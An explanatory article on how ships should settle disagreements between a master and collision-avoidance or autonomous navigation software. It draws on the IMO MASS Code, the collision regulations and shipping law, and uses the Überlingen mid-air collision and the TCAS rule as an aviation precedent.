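# Protocols for conflicts between human judgement and machine recommendations in high-risk situations at sea

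## What a conflict between a master and a machine is

A conflict between a master and a machine arises when the person in command of a ship and a system that recommends or carries out manoeuvres choose incompatible actions, such as turning to starboard and holding course. The same problem arises between a ship and the people ashore who supervise or steer it. A protocol is a procedure, fixed in advance, that determines whose decision stands and when, and what happens if nobody decides.

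The question of conflict between a master and a machine hardly came up while bridge instruments only measured and warned. Software now proposes manoeuvres on some merchant ships and steers others. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), a non-mandatory code for cargo ships that work autonomously or under remote control. It took effect on 1 July 2026.

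### The people and systems involved

The master commands the ship and is responsible for its safe operation. Because the master has to sleep, an officer of the watch, who is a qualified navigator, runs the bridge on the master's behalf for much of the day and calls the master when in doubt. The first person to disagree with a machine may therefore be this officer, and the master may need several minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation.

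The machine may be a decision-support system, which recommends an action for a human to carry out, or an autonomous navigation system, which can navigate the ship without human intervention under specified conditions.

A remote operations centre is a place away from the ship where people can operate some or all of its functions. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) distinguishes remote control, in which an operator there steers the ship in real time, from remote supervision, in which the operator watches and steps in only when necessary. Under the MASS Code, the master may work from such a centre unless there are people on board, in which case the master should be on board too. Several masters may take turns during one voyage, but IMO allows only one to be responsible at any moment.

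Two other parties, the shipping company and the coastal authority, are less directly involved. The company writes the safety procedures, and IMO expects it to document how tasks are divided between the company, the ship and the centre, so a protocol would normally be one of the company's documents. The coastal authority is the government or port body responsible for traffic off a coast or in a harbour. It often works through a vessel traffic service, whose staff track ships on radar and talk to them by radio. IMO classes these services as third parties, meaning that they deal with the ship without operating it.

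### Four kinds of conflict

In the mildest kind of conflict, the machine can only advise, and the human disagrees with its advice. For example, the software recommends a turn to starboard, but the officer sees a cluster of small fishing boats there and would rather slow down. If the disagreement is not resolved, the officer's choice stands because the software cannot move the rudder.

The conflict is different once the machine is steering, because the human then wants to stop an action already under way. Suppose an autonomous navigation system begins a turn to avoid a ferry, and a remote operator watching the camera feed notices a rowing boat in the new path. The turn continues until somebody cancels it, so the machine's choice stands for as long as the operator delays.

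Sometimes an automatic protection blocks or reverses a human's action. For example, a master calls for full power to keep the ship off the rocks, but the engine's safety system cuts the power to protect the engine because the oil pressure has fallen.

A conflict between ship and shore can arise without any software, when the shore gives an order and the master refuses it. For example, a port authority instructs a ship to anchor outside the harbour, but the master judges that the anchor will not hold in the rising wind and heads for open water. On a conventional ship, the shore can only give orders. If a remote operations centre can also steer the ship, the centre and the master may send conflicting commands to the same rudder.

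In each case, if there is no protocol, the person or system already in control determines the outcome. It may be the right one to do so, but nobody chose it for that reason.

### How collision-avoidance software reaches a recommendation

The software uses two main sources of data. Radar measures the range and bearing of surrounding objects. The automatic identification system (AIS) receives the position, course and speed that other ships broadcast. Newer systems add cameras and other sensors, and the software merges the data into a single track for each ship.

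From each track it calculates the closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance the two ships will reach if both keep their course and speed, and the time left until then (TCPA). If r is the other ship's position relative to one's own ship and v is its relative velocity, then

TCPA = −(r · v) / |v|²

CPA = |r + v × TCPA|

A ship is steering north at 15 knots. Another ship, 5 nautical miles to the east and 6 to the north, is steering west at 12 knots. Relative to the first ship, the second moves 12 nautical miles west and 15 south every hour. The time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) is (5 × 12 + 6 × 15) / (12² + 15²), or 150/369 of an hour, about 24 minutes. The distance between the ships at that point (CPA) is 0.16 nautical miles, or about 290 metres, which is less than the length of the largest container ships.

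The result is sensitive to small errors. If the second ship is really making 13 knots, the distance barely changes, but that ship passes ahead of the first instead of astern.

Next the software has to choose a rule. The rules come from COLREG, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, which governments reproduce in national law, as in the Irish Statute Book's *Collision Regulations (Ships and Water Craft on the Water) Order, 1984*. Under Rule 7, a risk of collision exists if the compass bearing of an approaching ship does not appreciably change, and in the example it shifts by only about one degree in the first twelve minutes. Each ship's duty then depends on how the two are approaching each other. An overtaking ship keeps clear of the one ahead. Two power-driven ships meeting head-on both turn to starboard. When two such ships cross, the one with the other on its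 own starboard side gives way and, if it can, avoids passing ahead. The other ship, called the stand-on vessel, keeps its course and speed.

In the example the northbound ship gives way. Typically the software tests various courses and speeds, discards those that pass too close, break a rule or lead into shallow water or a third ship, and recommends one of the rest. An immediate turn of 30 degrees to starboard would raise the CPA to about 2.2 miles, and slowing to 10 knots on the old course would raise it to about 1.4. Both figures ignore the minutes that a large ship needs to turn or slow down. If the company has set the minimum passing distance at two miles, only the turn qualifies; at one mile, both do. An officer who prefers to slow down may therefore accept the machine's measurements and disagree only with the company's threshold.

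The measurements can be wrong too. AIS shows only ships that are transmitting, and radar can miss small craft. Rule 7 forbids assumptions based on scanty information, "especially scanty radar information".

### Why the collision rules leave room for judgement

Human navigators and the software go through the same steps, which Zhang and colleagues describe as assessing the situation, deciding which rule applies and taking action. The human and the machine can disagree at any of these steps, and COLREG often does not determine which of them is right.

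One reason a master and a machine can disagree is that the steering rules contain few numbers. A give-way ship must take early and substantial action and pass at a safe distance, but the rules give no figures for "early", "substantial" or "safe". Under Rule 17, the stand-on ship must at first hold its course and speed. It may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the other ship is not taking appropriate action, and it must do so once the other ship's action alone can no longer prevent a collision. A master and a machine could agree on every range and bearing and still differ by minutes on when each of those two moments comes.

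Rule 2(b) goes further, requiring navigators to take account of all dangers and any special circumstances, including the limitations of the vessels, that may make a departure from the rules "necessary to avoid immediate danger". The current printed edition, *COLREG* (2026), keeps this wording. Because the danger must be immediate and the departure necessary, the paragraph gives little support to a master who simply dislikes a recommendation while the other ship is still eight miles off. Under Rule 2(a), obeying the rules does not excuse neglect of a precaution that the ordinary practice of seamen requires. A machine that follows the steering rules to the letter can therefore still be wrong in law, as can a master who defers to it.

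Better sensors do not remove the difficulty, and in fog they can add to it. The crossing and head-on rules apply only to vessels in sight of one another, which COLREG defines as visual observation. In restricted visibility, ships that are not in sight of each other fall under Rule 19, under which neither is the stand-on vessel. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2020) points out that an infrared camera may detect a ship that no human eye could see. Software that treated this detection as sight would apply the wrong rules, and might hold the ship's course while the officer was preparing to turn.

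Norton Rose Fulbright's main example is the collision between the container ship *Ever Smart*, leaving the port of Jebel Ali, and the tanker *Alexandra 1*, which was waiting near the end of the channel for a pilot. The narrow-channel rule and the crossing rule appeared to conflict. *Alexandra 1* was moving at one or two knots on a course that wandered between 081 and 127 degrees, and the trial judge held that this was too ill-defined for the crossing rule to apply. The Court of Appeal agreed, but the UK Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 2021. Judges with years to think disagreed over which rule governed, so two navigators, or a navigator and a program, can reasonably reach different answers when they have only minutes. The firm notes that the programmer's position is harder in one respect, because a programmer has to settle the dilemma before it occurs.

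Several parties contributed to the accident. *Alexandra 1* was not transmitting on AIS, and its crew misunderstood a radio conversation. The port's traffic service had let it proceed to the channel entrance while *Ever Smart* was leaving. *Ever Smart* was making 11.8 knots, and its master realised that a collision was inevitable only three seconds before it happened. A rule about whose decision prevails would not have helped at that point, because until then nobody had noticed that there was a decision to make.

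### The six parts of a protocol

Any protocol needs a trigger, a named authority, a time limit, a default action, a means of override and a record. The MASS Code contains something close to each, though IMO wrote it for approving ships, not for settling disagreements.

| Part | What it settles | What IMO asks for in the MASS Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Which event opens the conflict, such as an officer rejecting advice while the CPA is under a mile | Alerts for failures and for systems about to exceed their design limits |
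| Named authority | Whose decision stands | One responsible master at any given time |
| Time limit | How long that person has to decide | "Ample time", with no figure |
| Default action | What the ship does if nobody decides in time | A fallback state when the ship leaves its operational envelope |
| Means of override | How a person takes over a function or cancels what it is doing | A simple, independent control with immediate effect |
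| Record | What the machine proposed, what the human chose, and when | Logs kept for at least 30 days, detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions |

The Code gives the designer of a protocol the least guidance on the default action. The operational envelope is the documented set of conditions and limits within which a ship may use its autonomous or remote functions, and the fallback state is a predefined condition that the ship enters when it can no longer stay within them. A disagreement does not in itself take a ship outside its envelope, since the master may disagree with the machine's recommendation even when every sensor is working and the weather is fine. Rule 8 of COLREG offers a partial answer by requiring a ship to slow down or stop if it needs more time to assess the situation. But slowing down is itself a manoeuvre, and a stand-on vessel that slows down departs from its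 duty to keep its speed.

Naming an authority achieves little if the other parts are missing. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, the legal scholar da Luz warns of a "capability gap", in which a master is responsible on paper but lacks the information, time or means to intervene. The time limit is the part most likely to expose such a gap, because it has to allow for the takeover, when control passes to the human who has to act.

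### What is in service and on trial in 2026

Most of the conflicts these systems could cause today would occur on ships with a full crew. HiNAS Control, made by the South Korean firm Avikus, detects other vessels, decides on a manoeuvre and carries it out. According to Marine Technology News' *Avikus Secures Contract to Supply Autonomous Navigation to 40 HMM Vessels* (2026), a January order from the carrier HMM took the firm past 100 units for existing large commercial ships. In April the Norwegian classification society DNV, which certifies ships and their equipment, gave the system type approval after three years of validation. Payne (2026), in *Avikus maritime self-piloting internationally certified*, calls this the first international approval of a mass-produced autonomous navigation system for several types of vessel. Avikus does not offer the system as a replacement for the crew, and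 states that a certified officer must keep watch at all times and that the captain keeps the final decision and can take manual control instantly.

Few ships operate without crews. In July 2026, Krogness described two Norwegian examples in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*. *Reach Remote 1*, a 24-metre vessel, surveys the seabed under remote control with nobody on board. The electric cargo ship *Marit* was built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, but it still carried two people who could take control while it awaited final approval. The developers want one shore crew to watch several ships at once. If more than one ship ran into trouble, that crew would pass responsibility to a second crew, which would add another handover when time is shortest.

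Other projects are at an earlier stage. An inland container vessel has made an autonomous demonstration run through the port of Rotterdam (The Maritime Executive, *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping*), and Avikus and three partners have agreed to study a "conditional unmanned bridge". In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of the classification society ABS, sees the industry moving from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones. Kei also finds that developers have paid too little attention to how people will supervise these systems and intervene in them.

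The rules are also provisional. Under the timetable in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), governments first gather experience with the voluntary code. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and have it enter into force on 1 January 2032.

### Who should prevail

There are four main views on who should prevail when a master and a machine disagree. The most traditional is that the master should have the last word, because the master carries the responsibility and may notice what the sensors miss. The second is that the machine should prevail when there are only seconds to act, just as airline pilots follow a collision-avoidance system's instruction to climb or descend even when air traffic control says otherwise. The third is that a company or coastal authority ashore should decide, because it may see more of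 the traffic and has to consider people and coastlines beyond the ship. The fourth is that no one should have permanent priority, and authority should pass from one to another under conditions agreed in advance.

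## The view that the master should have the last word

On the traditional view, the master's decision stands whatever the software recommends or the company's office prefers. Its supporters include shipmasters' associations, seafarers' unions, several governments and the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners. Existing law is close to this view, so anyone who wants the software or the office to have the last word has to explain how that would fit with rules shipping companies must already follow.

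### The case for the master

Supporters first argue that a person on the bridge can take account of things the software may miss. A master may see the lights of a fishing fleet, realise that the tug ahead is towing a barge on a long line, or remember that this ship turns slowly when fully loaded. The software may have no sensor for such facts, or may have the data but not be programmed to use it.

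Rule 2(b) of COLREG allows a departure from the collision rules to avoid immediate danger, and somebody has to recognise when that is necessary. Designers can prepare software for the exceptions they foresee, but Captain Elsayed argues in *MASS*, an article for the Nautical Institute's magazine *Seaways*, that no two emergencies are the same and that a competent person has to be on the spot, above all in the open sea, where help takes longer to arrive than it does near a coast.

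Elsayed also argues that people on board are careful because they want to stay alive. Masters refuse to leave port in bad weather, and offshore vessels return to base in the middle of a job because the master fears for the people on board. Elsayed considers this instinct for self-preservation a major safety factor that an uncrewed ship may lack, but gives no accident figures to show how much it contributes, and calls for more research. The instinct also gives less protection to people whose danger the master does not share. The master of a large container ship is in little personal danger from a collision with a rowing boat, and a master in a remote operations centre is in none. The argument therefore supports having a master on board, but offers little support for having one ashore.

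The master can have the last word without steering all the time. Elsayed accepts that the master may have little to do in normal operation, provided they have the authority and tools to take over at any moment.

At IMO, the argument from responsibility has been more prominent. Germany's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), a draft paper for the negotiations, proposes that the master should be responsible for safe operation at all times, in every mode of operation. It lists the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom and the Nautical Institute as co-sponsors, along with international federations of shipmasters' associations and transport workers' unions. The adopted Code contains this provision in almost the same words. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) also records the view that people must keep effective oversight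 in all modes. The report lists such views without recording how many supported them, so it is weak evidence of what most governments think, although the committee did adopt the Code.

A rule about who is responsible does not by itself settle whose decision stands. Supporters link the two through the principle that a person who has to answer for an outcome should be able to determine it. But moving part of the responsibility to the company that chose the software or the firm that made it would also satisfy that principle. The argument is therefore strongest where responsibility cannot be moved, and maritime law has long placed it on the master.

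### The master's authority in existing law

Companies that run merchant ships on international voyages must follow IMO's *International Safety Management (ISM) Code*, which became mandatory in 1998. The Code originated in the late 1980s, when accident investigators found major errors by managers ashore. In its first guidelines on safety management, IMO (1989) recognised the master's "overriding responsibility for the safe operation of the ship" and told companies to give the master the necessary support and authority.

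IMO's ISM Code requires each company to have a safety management system, the documented set of procedures by which it runs its ships. Under section 5.2, the company must establish in that system that the master has "the overriding authority and the responsibility to make decisions" about safety and pollution prevention.

If a protocol in those documents gave a machine final priority over the master, the company's manual would contradict itself. Section 5.1 requires the master to review the system periodically and report its deficiencies to the managers ashore, so a master who thinks a protocol leaves control with the software for too long can object months before any emergency.

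The other main provision is regulation V/34-1 of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). In the wording given by shipinspection.eu, a ship inspection website, the owner, the charterer, the operating company "or any other person" may not prevent or restrict the master from taking or executing decisions that are necessary, "in the master's professional judgement", for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment. A typical case would be a charterer who presses a master to sail into a storm to meet a delivery date. The UK's *Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997* put a similar ban into national law for British ships everywhere and foreign ships in UK waters.

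Because the regulation's standard is the master's professional judgement, a company probably could not justify interfering merely by showing that its software had calculated a better course. The regulation protects carrying out a decision as well as making it, so a company might be in breach if it left the master free to decide but installed software that blocked the resulting helm order.

That last point is open to dispute, because the regulation binds persons, and software is not a person. A court would have to decide whether the company had restricted the master by choosing and configuring the system.

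Neither provision makes the master's decision correct or excuses a master who decides badly. A statement in a manual also doesn't ensure that masters will use their authority, particularly if they depend on the company for their next contract. *Using the Master's Overriding Authority*, training guidance from the International Group of P&I Clubs (an association of shipowners' liability insurers), accompanies an animation about mooring and encourages crews to discuss the subject on board.

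### What the MASS Code gives the master

The MASS Code adds to these rules for ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions. It gives the master several powers, some much firmer than others.

The master's firmest power is to approve the voyage plan. Under paragraph 16.4.1.1, IMO expects that an autonomous navigation system will be unable to use a plan, or any modification of it, until the master has approved it and verified that it is correct. The provisions on collision avoidance give the master no such veto. They require the software's action to be timely, to stay within safe operating limits, and not to create another situation with intolerable risk.

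A turn to avoid a ferry takes the ship off its planned track, and the Code does not make clear whether such a turn is a modification that needs approval. If it were, the software would have to wait for the master before every evasive manoeuvre. A more plausible reading is based on paragraph 16.4.4, under which the system follows the route within predefined limits of deviation and alerts the master if circumstances require it to depart from the plan. The master would then exercise much of their control before the voyage, for example by refusing to approve a plan that allows wide deviations in a narrow strait.

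Once the ship is under way, the master's main power is the override. Paragraph 4.28 defines this as taking over control of functions or systems "that are under autonomous or remote operation". Under paragraph 16.5, the means of override should be simple to operate and independent of the system it controls, and it should take effect immediately. Independence matters because a frozen computer cannot process a request to hand over control. A separately wired switch would meet the condition of independence, but a button on the navigation system's touchscreen probably would not.

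To use an override well, people need to understand what the machine is doing. Under paragraph 8.7, all crew and remote operators who manage the ship's operations should therefore be able to interpret the system's outputs, supervise the system, verify its decisions where appropriate, and intervene. Paragraph 10.7 requires software designers to support this by supplying accurate and timely information and showing at any time how well the system is performing.

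IMO says in paragraph 8.7.2 that crew and remote operators should always be ready to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". No operator could meet that standard, because every takeover carries some risk, so a flag state (the country where the ship is registered) will have to read it as an aim.

Under paragraph 13.4.3, when an emergency alarm sounds, "dedicated human operators, including the master" should be able to take control until the emergency is over. This helps once the machine or the crew has detected the danger and raised the alarm, but it helps less when the software gives a wrong answer with high confidence, because that error would not trigger the alarm. The master can still use the ordinary override, but has to notice the error unaided.

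The master's "overriding authority" appears only in paragraph 11.2.3.5 of the MASS Code, as one item in a list of things for the company to consider when it writes procedures for the safety and well-being of its personnel. But the MASS Code does not replace the ISM Code, whose stronger wording in section 5.2 still applies.

### What the Code leaves open

The Code does not specify how quickly a human must be able to take over. Paragraph 8.7.4 calls for "ample time", paragraph 10.7 for a time frame that minimises risk and disruption, and paragraph 16.5 for control that passes immediately. The last requirement concerns the switch rather than the person who needs "ample time", so a manufacturer could fit a switch that works within a second on a ship whose operator needs three minutes to understand the traffic.

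There is also no test for when to override. People should be able to do so "if required", and the master should have the means to intervene "when necessary", but IMO does not define either phrase. Suppose the software plans to pass another ship at 1.4 nautical miles and the master would prefer two. The master is plainly allowed to override the software, but it is hard to call the override necessary.

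A company that fills this gap has to decide when the master may override the software. If preference alone is enough, the master has complete authority but may cancel many sound manoeuvres. If the master may override only in immediate danger, the software will in practice decide almost everything, and the master will take control when the least time remains. An intermediate test, such as reasonable doubt about what the software has detected, would let the master intervene earlier, but not on preference alone. Any such restriction would still have to leave the master free to make the decisions that SOLAS protects.

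The Code also has no rule for a machine that blocks a human. Its definition of override covers only functions under autonomous or remote operation. If a master on the bridge is steering by hand and a safety system blocks the order, neither the master nor the system is overriding anything in the Code's sense. The definition also does not limit overriding to humans, so it would cover software that took control of the rudder from a remote operator, although this would be hard to reconcile with the master's right to intervene.

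The Code also leaves open who may act for the master. Paragraph 8.7 extends the ability to override to officers and remote operators, but the Code does not specify what happens if one of them cancels a manoeuvre that the master had accepted. The IMO committee considered the delegation of the master's tasks and concluded that separate provisions were unnecessary at this stage. A company would have to address this in its own procedures, for instance by letting the officer of the watch override first and call the master afterwards.

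The committee chose to leave some of these gaps for later. Saudi Arabia had proposed adding human–automation interaction to the Code, but the committee preferred to consider it during the experience-building phase, the trial period in which governments collect evidence on how the voluntary Code works.

### The Code's status and the road to a mandatory version

For now, governments decide how much force the Code has. It applies where a flag state finds other instruments impracticable or insufficient for a ship's autonomous or remote functions. The clauses on the voyage plan and the override are in the third part, which sets out goals and expected performances. A flag state can agree to waive chapters of that part, depending on how the ship will operate. The clauses on human oversight are in the second part, whose principles IMO intends to apply in all cases.

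IMO plans to develop the mandatory version in 2028, probably through a new chapter of SOLAS. The targets are adoption in 2030 and entry into force in 2032. In May 2026 several delegations called these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept the 2030 target for adoption, which it may revisit.

The same group ran out of time to draft a framework for the experience-building phase, so that task passed to the committee's next session. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), a letter inviting governments to attend, gives the dates as 14 to 18 December 2026, so there was no outcome to report in early December. Besides the framework, the working group's draft instructions cover a report template and specifications for a shared data store.

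Da Luz recommends testing attempted overrides under time pressure, with poor connections, and after software updates that change which tasks fall to the human. Da Luz thinks near misses and failed interventions may be more informative than uneventful voyages because they show when the master can no longer use their authority. A template limited to accidents would miss overrides that worked and those a master considered but did not attempt.

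### Responsibility without the means to act

A serious objection to this view is that the master may have the last word only in name, because of what da Luz calls a "capability gap" between a master's responsibility and the means to fulfil it.

A master who has the last word may still lack the information or time to use it. The master has no basis for disagreeing with a display that shows only "turn 30 degrees to starboard", but would have one if it also showed the detected ships, the rule applied and the expected passing distance. Da Luz holds that the master need not be able to reconstruct every computation, as long as the explanation allows an informed judgement of whether the output is reliable in the conditions the system was designed for. Even a well-informed master may not have enough time if the data link is slow or the machine acts too fast.

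The way operations are organised can also limit the master's last word. When a remote operations centre serves several ships, alerts from one may arrive while its staff are dealing with another. An earlier IMO working group supported in principle the idea that one master could be responsible for several ships at once. Germany and its co-sponsors wanted to leave the idea to the experience-building phase, and the adopted Code does not set out conditions for it. If two of those ships were in danger at the same time, the master could hardly give both decisions careful thought.

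Rescue at sea illustrates the problem. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges states to require masters to help people in danger. A master ashore may correctly decide to rescue survivors but be unable to do so because the ship has no crew and no equipment to lift them from the water. Da Luz points out that the failure would then lie in the design of the ship and the centre, however clear the master's authority was.

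Those who want the master to have the last word can accept most of this. Da Luz calls keeping a human master "an important regulatory choice" and wants regulators to make the master's command real rather than abolish it. If the displays are poor, the company can improve them, and if one operator has too many ships, it can hire another. Supporters of this view can therefore treat a capability gap as a reason to equip the master better, not to give the machine the final decision.

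The reply is convincing about information and organisation, but weaker about time. Two ships closing at 20 knots cover 500 metres in about 49 seconds. If one of them turns unexpectedly at that distance, an operator who needs a minute to understand the situation cannot usefully have the last word. The company could make such moments rarer by slowing the ship in traffic, although voyages would take longer, but it cannot prevent other ships from manoeuvring suddenly. The master's priority therefore needs either a limit for cases in which no human could respond in time, or a default action that the master has approved beforehand.

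### The master as the person who takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish raised a different worry in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), arguing that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over the failure. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

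Elish's cases come from outside shipping. In the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control room light went out when the system signalled a valve to close, but the valve had stuck open. The operators misjudged the state of the reactor. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft while trying to understand conflicting indications. In both cases people made mistakes, but blaming them alone would leave out the design that had misled or surprised them. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens.

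After an accident, a master who had an override can be blamed either for not using it when the machine was wrong or for causing the collision by using it when the machine was right. Anyone can point out that the master was responsible at all times and had a switch within reach. Masters who expect this may choose whatever will be easiest to defend afterwards, which could often mean leaving the software alone. The machine would then have the last word in practice, although the master would still be liable.

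The MASS Code offers some protection. Under paragraph 10.5, IMO expects those who develop, deploy or operate software to have mechanisms for accountability, and the software should be traceable to them. The ship's logs should help investigators see what the software decided. But the Code does not determine civil or criminal liability. da Luz notes that practice under the voluntary Code may still shape what governments and the industry come to regard as reasonable. A rule that the master must always be ready to take over could therefore count against a master in court.

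Supporters of the master's authority have a good reply to the version of the objection that says the override exposes the master to blame. Without the override, the master would still be responsible in law but would have lost the only means of preventing the accident. A seafarers' union can consistently distrust how companies use the master's responsibility and still insist on the master's authority.

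The reply does not help a master who never had time to use that authority. In that case the master's responsibility has to be limited, so that they are not held responsible for failing to override the machine in less time than trained people need. A company could write this limit into its protocol and promise not to discipline the master, but that would not bind a prosecutor or a foreign court.

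## The view that the machine should prevail: the collision-avoidance rule in aircraft

Airline pilots already work under a rule that puts a machine's instruction above a person's. If the collision-avoidance system instructs them to climb, they climb, even if an air traffic controller has just ordered them to descend. The rule covers one kind of emergency and usually applies for well under a minute. It is the best precedent for those who want a ship's software to overrule its master in the last moments before a collision.

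The case for the rule holds even if the machine is no cleverer than the pilot, because time is short and neither the pilot nor the controller knows what the machine in the other aircraft is instructing its crew to do.

### How the system works

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) works independently of the ground. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio, and they reply with their altitude. It works out distance from the delay before each reply and bearing from a directional antenna. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' report on the Überlingen collision, gives the range as up to 40 nautical miles ahead and about 9,000 feet above and below.

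Every second, TCAS recalculates the time left before the closest approach, which is roughly the distance divided by the closing speed. At cruising height, it issues a traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic") when 48 seconds remain. The pilots then look for the other aircraft but do not manoeuvre. When 35 seconds remain, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". These instructions concern only vertical speed.

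If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". If both units select the same direction, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its selection. The pilots see none of this exchange. On a conventional installation, they are expected to disconnect the autopilot, start the manoeuvre within five seconds and reach 1,500 feet per minute. When the danger has passed, TCAS announces "clear of conflict" and they return to the level the controller assigned.

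Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height when the advisories come, 35 seconds before they would meet. Each crew takes five seconds to react and another three to build up vertical speed. An aircraft that follows its advisory will have climbed or descended about 700 feet by the time the two cross. If both crews obey, they pass about 1,400 feet apart. If one obeys and the other stays level, the gap is about 700 feet. If one obeys and the other goes the same way at the same rate, there is no gap. A pilot who does the opposite of the advisory therefore cancels the separation the other crew gains by obeying.

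### The near miss over Japan

This nearly happened on 31 January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft were converging south-west of Tokyo. A trainee controller meant to tell a DC-10 to descend but gave the flight number of a Boeing 747, and the 747's crew began to descend. TCAS then instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller's order while the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

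The two aircraft missed each other by about 135 metres, because the 747's pilots saw the DC-10 and dived beneath it. The dive injured about 100 people on board. Japan asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, to make clear which instruction has priority. By the time the Japanese investigators published their report in July 2002, the same sequence of events had led to a collision over Germany that killed 71 people.

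### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels with a crew of two. Both were at 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed at right angles near Lake Constance, and air traffic control in Zurich was handling both.

In Zurich, one controller was working two positions while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had removed the visual conflict warning from his screen and cut the direct telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the conflict about two minutes before the collision but could not get through to Zurich. The Zurich controller was busy with a third aircraft and saw the problem too late.

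| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb, just as the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS wants a climb, and the commander answers, "He is guiding us down" |
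| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend, and the Tupolev crew acknowledge it |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Either instruction to the Tupolev, the controller's to descend or TCAS's to climb, could have worked if everyone had acted on it. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If the Tupolev had climbed, it would have passed well above the descending Boeing. The aircraft collided because both descended, the Tupolev's crew following the controller and the Boeing's crew following TCAS. The controller did not know about the advisories because TCAS had no automatic link to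 his screen.

The procedures of the time gave the Tupolev's commander poor guidance. ICAO's operating procedures described TCAS as an aid and left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict, a discretion close to what maritime law still gives a master. An ICAO annex warned against manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, but most of that annex is technical specification. The Tupolev's flight manual described the controller's instructions and the crew's own lookout as the most important means of avoiding a collision, but also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to an advisory. The crew had passed a TCAS course but had never practised in a simulator.

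The BFU named two immediate causes, the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the advisory. It also blamed the contradictory rules and the staffing in Zurich. The BFU accepted that a pilot should in principle have the final decision, but its main argument for giving TCAS priority was that the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". The Tupolev's commander could have known what the Boeing's crew were hearing only if he understood that the system coordinates its advisories.

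Some of the countries involved disagreed with parts of this account, and BFU printed their statements with the appendices, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata* (2004). Russia argued that its crew could not have climbed, because the controller had told them there was traffic above them and to their right, when it was on their left. This message helps to explain why the crew kept descending, but not why they first decided to descend, because it came some 16 seconds after the advisory to climb. Switzerland pointed out that the Tupolev also went below the level the controller had assigned, and that simulations showed the aircraft would have stayed safely apart if both crews had followed their first advisories.

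TCAS had a weakness too. The version on both aircraft could reverse its advisories if a crew went the wrong way, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two descended almost side by side, so no reversal came, and the Boeing's crew died even though they had followed their advisory. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a study by the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, describes the remedy in the next version, 7.1. When one aircraft fails to respond, that version can reverse the instruction to the other if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain.

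### The rule that followed

In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey resolution advisories regardless of what a controller orders before, during or after them. ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow an advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

The main exception is an advisory that would endanger the aircraft if the crew followed it. Stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings therefore take precedence over TCAS. Before the accident, the Boeing operator's manual also let pilots disregard an advisory if they had positively identified the other aircraft and clearly did not need to deviate. Under current European guidance, they should follow it even then.

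Under the rule, once a crew reports that it is following an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path but may pass on information about other traffic. The controller resumes responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart from others after acknowledging the crew's report that it is returning to its assigned level.

This protocol is unusually complete, with an unmistakable trigger, a clear authority, a five-second limit and a defined end. Its weak point is the default action, because the aircraft continues as before if the pilots do nothing. The machine therefore prevails only when a human follows its instruction.

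### How often pilots follow the advisory

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, measured how often pilots comply with resolution advisories. They used twelve months of radar recordings from the busy airspace of western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. An aircraft's transponder reports each advisory to the ground, so they could compare the instruction with the aircraft's vertical speed afterwards. They analysed 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, although the messages for 144 of these lacked enough detail to judge the response.

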